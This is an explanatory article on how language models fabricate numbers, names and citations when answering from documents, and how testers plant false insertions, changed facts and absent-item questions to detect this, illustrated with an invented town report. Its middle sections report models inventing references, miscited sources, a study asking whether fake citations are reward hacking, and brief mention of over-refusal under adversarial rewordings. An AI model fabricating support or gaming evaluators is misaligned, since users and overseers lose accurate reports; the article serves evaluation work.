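# Fabricated details in answers drawn from documents, and how to test for them with planted numbers and citations

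## What it means for an answer to be grounded in a document

People often use language models to answer questions about a document, such as a contract, a medical record or a pile of research papers. An answer is grounded in that document, called the source, when the source supports it. A grounding failure occurs when a model presents a statement as coming from the source but the source does not support it. Fabricated details are specific items, such as a number, a name, a quotation or a citation, that the model has invented. They are an especially awkward kind of grounding failure because they look just like details copied carefully from the source. Testers look for them by planting, which means altering the document or asking about something that is not in it, and then comparing the answer with what they know the document contains.

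### How a model answers from a document

To give a model a document, someone puts the text in the model's input, along with the question and usually an instruction to answer only from that text. A short document is included in full. For a large collection, a search program first selects passages that seem relevant, and the model receives only those. This second method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), after Lewis and colleagues (2020), *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system combined the model's training memory, which papers call parametric knowledge, with a searchable body of text that its operators could replace with a newer one. Aaron Tay (2025), in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, describes basic RAG as three steps, which are searching for passages, giving them to the model with the question, and having the model write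 an answer.

The writing happens one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, give the standard formula, which written out is:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the input, including the document, and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the answer. Each token depends on the input and the tokens before it. What the model learned in training has no separate symbol because it is stored in the parameters of the function p. The document and training therefore both affect every token, and the product doesn't show which of them supplied a given number or name.

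When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model usually follows the document. Jeripity Venkata (2026) found in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single contradicting sentence 99.1% of the time, but 85.1% once it had already given its own answer.

### An example document

A small invented document makes the distinctions easier to see. Dunmarrow is an imaginary town, and its council has published a two-page report on a bicycle-lane trial. The main text runs as follows:

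> From March to August 2025 the council closed a car lane on Mill Street and gave the space to cyclists. The new lane is 1.8 kilometres long (Figure 1) and follows a design that councillors saw in Copenhagen, the capital of Denmark. Automatic counters of the type that Pell and Arkwright (2018) describe recorded an average of 420 bicycles per weekday in February, before the trial, and 630 in August, its last month (Figure 2). At rush hour, drivers took 40 seconds longer to travel the length of the street, a delay close to the one that Hestrup (2021) measured elsewhere. The council also surveyed residents, using the questions from Moran and Tisdale (2022), and 58 per cent of respondents wanted the lane to stay. A permanent lane would fit the transport plan in Dunmarrow Town Council (2023). Figure 3 shows the crossing at Station Road.

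The text contains five statistics, not counting dates: 1.8 kilometres, 420 bicycles, 630 bicycles, 40 seconds and 58 per cent. It cites four references, which are invented, as is the town. There are three illustrations: a map of the route, a bar chart of the two weekday counts and a photograph of the crossing.

The word "figure" is ambiguous because it can mean a number or a numbered chart or picture. Someone who asks for "the figure for August" might want 630 or the bar chart, and a tester who doesn't specify which cannot tell a wrong answer from a misread question. Using "statistic" for the number and "illustration" for the chart or picture avoids this problem.

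Suppose a user asks how cycling on Mill Street changed during the trial. "The average weekday count rose from 420 bicycles in February to 630 in August" is a grounded answer. Adding "and accidents fell by 12 per cent" would make it ungrounded, because the report contains nothing about accidents. The two correct figures probably make the invented one more convincing.

### Grounded and true

The answer with 420 and 630 is grounded even though nothing about Dunmarrow is true. An answer can be grounded or true without being both. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave models one-sentence documents and asked questions such as what the capital of France is. Their example covers three of the four possible combinations of grounded and true, and a plain wrong answer fills in the last row.

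| Sentence in the document | Answer | Grounded? | True? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | yes | yes |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | yes | no |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | no | yes |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Lyon | no | no |

People argue mostly about the third row. Tay gives a more realistic example, in which the retrieved passage includes the Eiffel Tower's height and completion date, and the answer adds that the tower is in Paris. This is common knowledge, but the passage does not mention it. A true answer can even contradict the source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but fails to follow the text.

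Tay counts even a true statement as a failure if it comes from outside the cited source, because academic readers want citations they can check. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) is more permissive, and accepts additions from background knowledge in summaries if they are correct. That seems reasonable for a sports report, but it is harder to defend when the user has said "answer only from this document", which is the usual instruction in a planted test.

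Evaluators have to choose a standard before they can judge an answer. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. ("Hallucination" is the common name for a model's unfounded statements.) A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that an error, while one who works on general questions might not. Liu and colleagues ask every evaluator to specify what counts as the truth and which source prevails in a conflict; for answers drawn from documents, that source is the document.

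Even so, their definition is looser than groundedness in one respect. It counts only false claims as hallucinations, and it labels a claim unknown if nobody can evaluate it. The 12 per cent fall in accidents might get that label, since nothing in the Mill Street report confirms or contradicts it. But it is clearly a grounding failure, because the answer was supposed to come from the report.

Groundedness is also a relation between an answer and a text, so it does not depend on how the model produced the answer. In the first row of the table, "Paris" is grounded even if it came entirely from training memory. Asking the model where it got the answer does not settle the matter. Afendulev and colleagues asked this of four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, swapping the document after the model had answered but before asking about the source. The swap changed none of the replies. When they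 instead copied in the internal state from another run that had produced the same answer, the reply switched to match that run in every eligible case. The replies therefore depend on a trace of the earlier processing, but the experiments do not establish that the replies are accurate in general.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Much of the literature sorts grounding failures into intrinsic and extrinsic errors, though the meaning of these labels has shifted. Maynez and colleagues applied them to one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. An intrinsic error misrepresents material in the source. One article named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and a summary called him a "former London mayor". An extrinsic error adds material that the source does not contain, even if it is true. Another summary correctly dated the same election to 2016, but the article gave no year. Maynez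 and colleagues did not count paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article as errors. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one of the two kinds of error, and over 90% of the extrinsic additions were false. The systems that wrote the summaries are long obsolete, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) makes the same division, and calls output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. In the Mill Street example, a count of 580 bicycles for August would be intrinsic, and the fall in accidents would be extrinsic.

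*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) then redefined intrinsic and extrinsic errors, because models now write a great deal without any source document, so "adding to the source" often has no meaning. Under the new definitions, an intrinsic error contradicts the input or lacks support in it, and an extrinsic error is inconsistent with the training data. Both are separate from factuality, which is correctness about the world. A model that repeats a mistake from its training data is wrong but, by these definitions, has not hallucinated.

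In the running example, the invented fall in accidents is extrinsic under the 2022 definition from Ji and colleagues and intrinsic under the 2025 HalluLens definition. (Even the HalluLens boundary is not perfectly clean, because Bang and colleagues also describe extrinsic errors as ones that the input can neither support nor refute.) Agnimo and colleagues adopt the newer definition, while the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older one. Readers therefore cannot interpret a published rate of "extrinsic hallucination" without knowing which definition it uses. The term "grounding failure" avoids this problem because it covers both contradictions and unsupported additions.

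### Kinds of support

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that a yes-or-no judgement of support is too blunt even for simple questions. They gave four commercial systems a report about an invented company, Acme, with total revenue of $847.2 million, and asked for its revenue. The answers differed, but all four would pass as grounded. One system repeated the number, another quoted it with some of the surrounding words, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth made the small assumption that "revenue" meant "total revenue".

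Their proposed taxonomy sorts statements by how they relate to the source. Its candidate categories are easy to apply to Mill Street:

| Relation to the source | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| Direct quotation | "an average of 420 bicycles per weekday in February" |
| Paraphrase | On a typical weekday in August the counters registered 630 bicycles. |
| Deduction | The weekday count was 50 per cent higher in August than in February. |
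| Induction | A similar lane on another street in Dunmarrow would attract cyclists. |
| Support that rests on an assumption | Most residents want the lane to stay. |

The 50 per cent figure does not appear in the report, but it follows by arithmetic, since 630 − 420 = 210 and 210 is half of 420. A scorer who only searches the document for the number will therefore mark a correct answer as a fabrication. The statement about residents fails less obviously, since it holds only if the people who ignored the survey think like the people who replied.

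Nobody has yet tested this proposal on readers or annotators. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that almost any inference rests on some unstated premise, so the last category could absorb the others. Results from a coarser scheme suggest that this worry is justified. In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people trace sentences back to their sources and label each link as quotation, compression (a summary or paraphrase), inference or other. They measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Depending on the language and the number of documents, agreement on which source sentence was involved was between 0.60 and 0.74. Agreement on the kind of link was lower in every group, between 0.49 and 0.62.

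Models have the same difficulty. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to answer questions and label the support for each sentence. Most coped with quotation but did much worse on inference. Inference is also fairly common. In *VisProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,941 questions about scientific documents and labelled 76.91% of the supporting regions as quotation, 2.84% as compression and 20.25% as inference, which includes calculation.

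A tester has to set a threshold somewhere in this range, and existing rules set it at different points. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation for a commercial checking tool, counts a claim as grounded only if the source entails it completely. The scoring instructions in *RankJudge* (2026), a system for generating test conversations, accept reasonable inferences and combinations of several statements. The sentence "The new lane brought more cyclists to Mill Street" fits the counts, but February is colder than August, and the weather alone might explain the rise. The sentence fails Google's rule but could well pass RankJudge's, which would then give the same set of answers a lower error rate.

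Strictness can also lead a system to miss valid inferences. Tay told Google's NotebookLM, a tool for questioning one's own documents, that Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1 January 1959, and asked whether Lee was born after 2 January 1959. NotebookLM failed to infer that he was not, while GPT-4o succeeded. Caution helped on another question, about an abstract that reported on gender-related concepts in papers. Several systems, including GPT-4o, jumped to a conclusion about the authors' gender, but NotebookLM did not. These are anecdotes from early 2025, but they suggest that a tester should decide which inferences to allow before looking at any answers.

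### Three planted tests

With an ordinary document, the page and the training memory mostly agree, so a correct answer reveals little about which one the model used. Testers plant details to make the two differ. In a false insertion, the tester adds a made-up statistic or citation, such as a sixth statistic in the Mill Street report, and checks whether it appears in the answer. With a changed fact, the tester replaces a true detail, such as by making Copenhagen the capital of Norway, and checks whether the answer matches the page or the training memory. With an absent-item question, the tester asks about something the source does not contain, such as Figure 4 in a report with three illustrations.

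## How fabricated details enter answers that have a source

Each planted test catches some kinds of fabricated detail and misses others, so a tester needs to know what kinds exist and why models produce them. The causes are less settled than the kinds, and much of the evidence about them comes from small models, older models or experiments in which the model had no document.

### Five forms of fabrication

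Suppose a model has the whole Mill Street report and writes the sentences in the middle column.

| Form | Sentence in the answer | What the report contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added specific | The council surveyed 1,140 residents. | A survey, but no number of residents |
| Moved number | Cycling on Mill Street rose by 58 per cent. | 58 per cent as the share of respondents who wanted the lane to stay |
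| Wrong passage | The August count was 630 (Figure 1). | The August count in the text and in Figure 2; Figure 1 is the route map |
| Invented reference | Lanes like this one reduce car traffic (Lindqvist and Osei, 2020). | Four references, none by these authors |
| Filled field | Pell, J. and Arkwright, S. (2018), "Counting Cyclists", *Journal of Street Design* | The two surnames and the year |

Checking whether each number in the answer appears in the source catches the 1,140 residents, a figure that is not in the report. It misses the 58 per cent, which is in the report but describes something else there. To catch a moved number, a scorer has to check what the number describes, which is harder to automate.

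Citations also need two checks. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) check first whether a cited work exists and then whether it supports the claim. In one example, a model cites the real paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and claims that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time, so a reader who only confirmed that it exists would have missed the error.

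Fan and colleagues started 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, and had another model ask follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but about 30% of its claims failed one of the checks, compared with about 60% without search. Errors about what the sources contain remained common even with search. These models had to find their own sources, so the rates don't apply to answers from a supplied document.

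Inventing a reference without a source document is a different failure from misrepresenting a document, because the model can draw only on what it learned in training. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search for the missing reference in a biomedical passage. Overall, 55.4% of responses named a paper that does not seem to exist. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

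Models probably fill in missing details largely because of the format of the request. A user might ask for a table of the trial's start date, length, cost and contractor when the report gives only the first two. An accurate table would have "not stated" in the last two columns, but a table with gaps looks unfinished. A request for a full bibliography creates the same problem, because the report gives only surnames and years. Plausible bibliographic details are easy to invent. In the biomedical study, even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, its author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically kept the real first author and invented the others.

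A single answer can mix fabricated and accurate details. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, reports a case from production use in which Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with "fabricated structural claims". Someone who checked only the numbers in that answer would have found nothing wrong. This is one observation, and Sánchez does not use it to estimate how often the model fabricates.

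### Correct answers with the wrong citation

The best measurements of wrong-passage citation come from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) in *CiteVQA*. They asked 20 models 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents, averaging 40.6 pages each and supplied as page images. For each part of an answer, the models had to give the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or picture that supported it.

To find out which parts of a document each answer depended on, the researchers hid the candidate elements one at a time and asked a strong model the question again. If the model could no longer answer correctly, they labelled the hidden element crucial.

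A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 5, and Ma and colleagues multiplied the average by 20 to get a score out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1. Ma and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which a model passes a question only if its answer earns at least 4 and its citation is good enough. A citation is good enough if the judge model gives it at least 4 for supporting the answer, or if the boxes match at least 60% of the crucial elements. GPT-5.4 passed on 59.0% of the questions.

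GPT-5.4's 87.1 is an average answer rating and its 59.0 is the percentage of questions on which it passed the stricter test, so the 28-point gap between them doesn't measure how many answers were correct but badly cited. An answer rated 3, for example, adds to the average but can never pass the stricter test. Comparing models is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same answer score as GPT-5.4, at 86.1, but passed on 76.0% of the questions. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 85.9 and passed on only 17.5%. Since the answer scores are so close, most of the difference in pass rates must come from the citations.

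In Ma and colleagues' breakdown, slightly misplaced boxes account for only 1.0% to 5.0% of a model's failures, while a wrong page or element accounts for 34.8% to 51.7%. The rest are wrong answers. *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources*, The Decoder's news report on the benchmark, adds that the Gemini 3 models found the correct page in over 87% of cases. Qwen3-VL-235B, the best open model on the stricter test, did so in just under 58%.

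A model can get an answer right and its citation wrong in two ways. It might have known the answer from training and attached a plausible location afterwards, or it might have read the right passage and then reported the location badly. Ma and colleagues removed every question that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without the documents, which makes the first explanation less likely, although a stronger model may know things that Qwen does not. Afendulev and colleagues found that a model's report of where it got an answer can be insensitive to the document in front of it, which fits the second explanation. In either case, a person checking the answer will not find the claim in the cited passage.

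### Training memory and the page

One way to separate the influence of the document from that of training memory is to calculate the probability of a token twice, once with the document in the input and once without it. If q is the question, d is the document and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ are the tokens written so far, the ratio for the next token yₜ is:

R = p(yₜ | q, d, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

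If the ratio is far above 1, the document made the token much more likely, and if it is near 1, the document made little difference. The probabilities below are invented to show what the comparison can and cannot detect.

| Detail in the answer | Without the report | With the report | R | Grounded? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 630 as the August count | 0.001 | 0.95 | 950 | yes |
| Denmark, as the country whose capital is Copenhagen | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.01 | yes |
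| 12 per cent, as the fall in accidents | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.2 | no |
| 420 as the August count | 0.001 | 0.03 | 30 | no |

The invented fall in accidents has a low ratio, but so does Denmark, which the report supports and the model could have produced without it. The moved number in the last row, 420, has a high ratio because the model could only have got it from the report. A low ratio is therefore a reason to look more closely at a detail, not proof of fabrication, and a high ratio does not rule fabrication out. The calculation also requires token probabilities, which a tester who sees only the finished text does not have.

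In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the components inside language models that are responsible for fabricated details. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those of the document. Sun and colleagues call the heads that mainly copy this information copying heads. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which adds information that the model stored during training. The attention heads and the feed-forward network add their outputs to a running total, which the model uses after the last layer to predict the next token.

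Sun and colleagues devised one score for the document's influence and another for the influence of training memory. For the document, they took the 10% of source tokens that an attention head weighted most heavily and measured how similar the model's internal representation of those tokens was to its representation of the token it was writing. For training memory, they measured how much the model's predictions changed between the input and output of each feed-forward network. They acknowledge that both scores are only proxies.

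They calculated these scores for Llama 2 7B on a collection of answers in which people had marked the hallucinations. The document score was higher for faithful answers in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. In the later layers, feed-forward networks changed the predictions more when the answer contained a hallucination. Further analysis suggested that the attention heads had usually found the right part of the document and that the model then lost the information while writing. If so, a model can hallucinate even when it has the correct passage and attends to it.

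Correlations like these could have another cause, so Sun and colleagues also added noise to the copying heads, amplified the feed-forward networks linked to hallucination, and measured how well the model still predicted the faithful answers. The model did worse than when they disturbed other components in the same way. This is good evidence that the components matter for faithful answers, but weaker evidence that they produced any particular fabricated detail, since the experiment did not trace individual details.

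The two scores also leave a lot unexplained. A detector that combined them separated faithful from hallucinated answers with an area under the curve of about 0.75 for Llama 2 7B and 0.82 for the 13B version, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study tested only small Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so current frontier models may not fail in the same proportions.

Training memory is not always harmful. When Llama 2's training memory already contained the correct answer, its copying heads used the document better and its feed-forward networks added less. When a page directly contradicts a model's training memory, current models mostly follow the page, although they sometimes correct it. Training memory probably does more harm when the page omits a detail, because the model then has no competing detail to copy.

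### Partial evidence

A document can be relevant to a question without containing the answer. Suppose someone asks how many cyclists used Mill Street on an average weekday in May, and a report has counts only for February and August (420 and 630). May is halfway between them, so a model could take the midpoint and answer "about 525", which looks like a finding from the report. Without the report, the model would have had much less to work with and might have declined to answer.

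*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context, meaning the text supplied with a question, as sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in that text. The answer need not be true, so a page with an error in it can still be sufficient, but the text must settle the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

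The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each question had sufficient context, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They also compared how often models declined to answer with and without retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o.

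Some of that fall is what retrieval is meant to achieve, since the passages often contained the answer. But when they did not, the models gave a wrong answer in many cases where they should have declined. Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may raise a model's confidence, whether or not it answers the question. That seems plausible, but they did not test it directly.

Joren and colleagues' results may understate the problem for someone who wants grounded answers, because they counted correct answers as successes even when the context was insufficient. Models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of those cases. Often the answer came from training, or from combining a fragment of the passage with something learned in training. Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and a few were labelling errors. If the models had been told to answer only from the passages, most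 of these answers would have been grounding failures.

The models in that study date from 2024 and are long outdated. More recent evidence is less direct. Sánchez gave six 2026 models 41 finance and insurance questions and a folder of documents to search. The folder held either only the documents needed for the answer or those documents plus irrelevant ones. With the irrelevant documents added, the share of runs in which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a wrong answer without being forced to answer rose from 14.8% to 32.5%. For Claude Fable 5 it fell from 10.6% to 5.7%, but in 55% of its runs the model used up its search budget and was then forced to answer. The models therefore differ a lot in whether they keep searching or answer from what they have found. Sánchez cautions that a wrong answer could come from a failed search, a misreading or a grading error, so these are not rates of fabrication.

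### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know.

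If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Guessing therefore raises the expected score only above 50% confidence with a 1-point penalty, and only above 75% with a 3-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the most influential existing benchmarks to adopt similar scoring. They think adding more hallucination tests would achieve little while the main leaderboards still reward guesses.

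They also argue that some errors arise before anyone grades the model. They treat producing false statements as a classification problem. If a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, it will generate some incorrect ones for statistical reasons. In their account, grading explains why later training fails to remove these errors.

This argument is about facts in general and needs some adjusting for answers drawn from a document. A model with the Mill Street report in its input needs little other information about Dunmarrow, but it has to identify which claims the report supports. At the research organisation RAND, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this skill in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*. They wrote claims about policy reports and asked AI systems to sort them into six categories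 of truthfulness, to distinguish problems such as unsupported assertions and partial inaccuracies. Overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%.

Random guessing among six equally sized categories would get about 17% right, so the systems had some ability to do the task. Confusing two neighbouring categories is also less serious than accepting an invented claim. But a system that misclassifies about half of someone else's claims may not be much better at spotting unsupported claims in its own answers. The researchers tested baseline configurations and recommend trying newer reasoning models, so the result does not show what the best current systems can do.

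The incentive argument does not establish how much fabrication comes from incentives and how much from inability. Separating the two requires an experiment, since a model might invent the number of survey respondents either because training rewarded confident answers or because it did not detect that the number was missing.

### Requests for citations

Naboulsi (2026) attempted such an experiment in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Here the measure would be whether an answer looks well sourced, and an evaluator who does not check the references cannot tell fake ones from real ones. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, so readers can see which predictions failed.

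The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific research and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for real but obscure works, and a third for works that do not exist. The models had no documents to read, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. Naboulsi tested four versions of each of three open model families, from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the finished assistant. The later versions have gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

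Each model answered every question under four instructions. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one encouraged the model to admit uncertainty, and one asked for a long answer but did not mention citations. This produced 43,200 answers. Naboulsi checked the citations against five databases and used a judge model with web search to review those that the databases did not confirm.

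| Models | Neutral question | Request for citations | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

Among post-trained models, asking for citations more than doubled the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation. Longer answers have more room for citations, but that explains only part of the increase. Asking for a long answer gave a rate of about 45%, some 28 points lower than asking for citations.

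The fall in the base models is less impressive because they rarely cite anything. One did so in only 5.3% of its answers, so there was little for it to fabricate. Naboulsi later added three models, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose raw rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the question asked for citations. With all 15 models, the base average barely moved, while the rise in post-trained models was almost the same as before.

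Naboulsi's main prediction about training was not confirmed. If models fabricate because fabrication is rewarded, post-training should increase it most for real but obscure works, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest. Fabrication for those works rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the finished ones, but it also rose for well-known works, and the difference between the two slopes was not statistically significant. The estimated odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), where 1 means no difference. With 15 models, the estimate was 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

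Reward hacking also doesn't explain the timing of the rise well. Most of the rise had happened by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The later stages, which reward some answers over others, added comparatively little. A model that has learned to imitate well-referenced answers, and then to follow instructions, might invent two references simply because the user asked for two.

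Naboulsi found that a simple model that judged answers only by the surface features of their citations preferred the post-trained answer in about 86% of pairs, largely because it contained more citations. This shows that an evaluator that doesn't check citations could reward fabrication, but it doesn't show that real training did so. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward-hacking explanation is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes with it.

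Another experiment suggests that a model's internal states differ when it fabricates a citation. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations. On new questions, the classifier separated fabricated from real citations with an area under the curve of 0.886. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same task, at 0.434. The difference therefore seems specific to citations, and it does not establish that the model knows it is inventing them.

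The study's most useful result for tests with a source document is the effect of asking for references. "Support every claim with a reference" is a common instruction, and it may lead a model to invent things it would not invent in response to a plain question. The size of the effect could be quite different when the document contains real references the model can copy. The study recorded no cases of a real work cited for a claim it does not support, so it provides no evidence about wrong-passage citation.

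### The wording of the question

A model can answer a question better in one wording than in another. "What share of respondents wanted the lane to stay?" and "Of the people who replied to the survey, what proportion were in favour of keeping the lane?" mean the same thing, and the answer to both is 58 per cent. A model that reads the report reliably should get both right.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, searched systematically for rewordings that make models unfaithful to their source. They kept the retrieved passages fixed and changed only the question, so a worse answer could not be the result of a worse search. A rewording q′ counted as equivalent to the original question q only if each entailed the other, according to a judge model. Among the equivalent versions, they looked for the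 one with the highest expected hallucination score:

q* = the q′ that maximises E[H(q′, c, y)]

Here c is the fixed set of passages, y is the model's answer, and H is higher when the answer is less faithful to c. E is the average over possible answers, since a model can answer the same question in different ways.

Sharma and colleagues adapted several search methods from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Some methods replaced individual words with near-synonyms. In another, a second model proposed new wordings and adjusted them according to how badly the first model had answered. Another left the question unchanged and added a meaningless ending of up to three tokens. They tested ten models, five open and five closed, on three datasets. Faithfulness fell by as much as 50% for GPT-5-mini.

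That number describes the worst wording that a determined search could find, and ordinary users do not run such searches. Some of the rewordings may also be less equivalent than they appear, because the second model's instructions suggested adding ambiguity and subtle hints, and a judge model was the only check on the results. Two of the methods also looked for wordings that made the reply "Unable to answer" more likely. When the passages do contain the answer, that reply is over-refusal, not fabrication, so invented details may not account for the whole fall in faithfulness.

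The result still matters for planted tests because a model could answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on another, even with the same document. A test with only one wording per question cannot detect this.

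## Choosing what to plant and building the test documents

Measuring how often a model fabricates details by checking its ordinary answers takes a lot of labour. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews from a machine-learning conference with the papers under review. They found 20 hallucinated claims, about one for every 58 reviews, so collecting 100 examples would have meant reading roughly 5,800 reviews. Errors are sometimes much more common, as Fan and colleagues found, but someone still has to check every claim. For *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), an annotation company charged 12 yuan to check a long image caption if it was accurate and 17 yuan if it contained a hallucination.

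Having other models label the errors is cheaper, but the labels can be badly wrong. In *MedHal-Loc* (2026), three models marked the erroneous words in 40 real medical hallucinations and mostly agreed with one another. A human expert then checked 18 of the marked passages and fully accepted only one. Most of the errors reversed the conclusion of a whole claim, so there was no single wrong phrase to mark.

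A planted item avoids most of this work because the tester knows its status before anyone reads an answer. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for using artificial errors, and adds that natural ones are infrequent and unpredictable. The study put errors into finished text to see whether models could detect them. A grounding test instead plants the item in the source document or the question, and the model writes its own answer.

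Planting details makes a test somewhat less realistic. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) warns that artificial errors in clinical notes may miss the complexity of real ones, which often depend on context. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish errors that arise naturally, errors that a model makes under arranged conditions, and errors that somebody has written. Planted tests belong in the second group. The model produces the fabrications itself, but their rate depends on the traps and doesn't measure how often such traps appear in ordinary documents.

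### What counts as a correct response

The same answer can be right under one instruction and wrong under another. The table gives the correct response to each kind of planted test under three common instructions.

| Test | "Report what the document says" | "Answer only from the document" | "Assess whether the claims are sound" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False insertion | Repeat it and attribute it to the document | Give it as the answer | Decline to endorse it, and note that the claim or its source needs checking |
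| Changed fact | Give the changed version | Give the changed version | Point out the conflict with what is generally known |
| Absent-item question | Reply that the document does not contain the item | Reply that the document does not contain the item, and add nothing from training memory | Reply that the item is missing and there is nothing to assess |

A model that repeats a false insertion is faithful under the first instruction but may fail under the third, because a claim can be grounded in the document and still be false.

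A model that doesn't flag a planted detail may not have failed, because it might have had no way to tell that the detail was fake. A model without web search cannot establish that a paper doesn't exist, and an invented injury statistic can be credible. A tester can reasonably expect such a model not to vouch for the paper, but probably shouldn't require it to declare the paper fake. A test that demands a definite verdict needs either a model that can search or a planted item that conflicts with the rest of the document or with common knowledge.

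Warnings are harder to score under the other two instructions. Suppose a model repeats the planted statistic and adds that it does not recognise the cited paper. The statistic is still correctly attributed and most users would welcome the warning, but it breaks a strict reading of "answer only from the document". A tester could reasonably allow or penalise it. The tester has to choose the instruction and the rule about warnings before reading the answers, because choosing them afterwards can make the same model look reliable or careless. A request like "summarise this for the council" is a poor test prompt because it leaves unclear whether the user wants any checking.

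### Choosing the item and making it searchable

The type of item to plant depends on which failure the tester wants to study. Numbers and dates are sensible details to start with. Qiu and colleagues analysed errors made by earlier models and found especially high hallucination rates for numerical details, and notable rates for people and man-made objects.

Qiu and colleagues also graded their artificial errors as obvious, moderate or subtle. In the Mill Street report, changing the length of the lane from 1.8 kilometres to 180 would be an obvious error, to 2.6 a moderate one and to 1.9 a subtle one. If a test mixes these without recording the grade of each error, its average score will be hard to interpret.

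A good planted item looks ordinary in the document and is easy to find in an answer. "50 per cent" would be a bad false statistic for the Mill Street report because a model can correctly calculate it from the two bicycle counts. A value like 37.4 per cent is better because it appears nowhere else and cannot be calculated from the other numbers. It would also still be recognisable if a model rounded it to "about 37 per cent".

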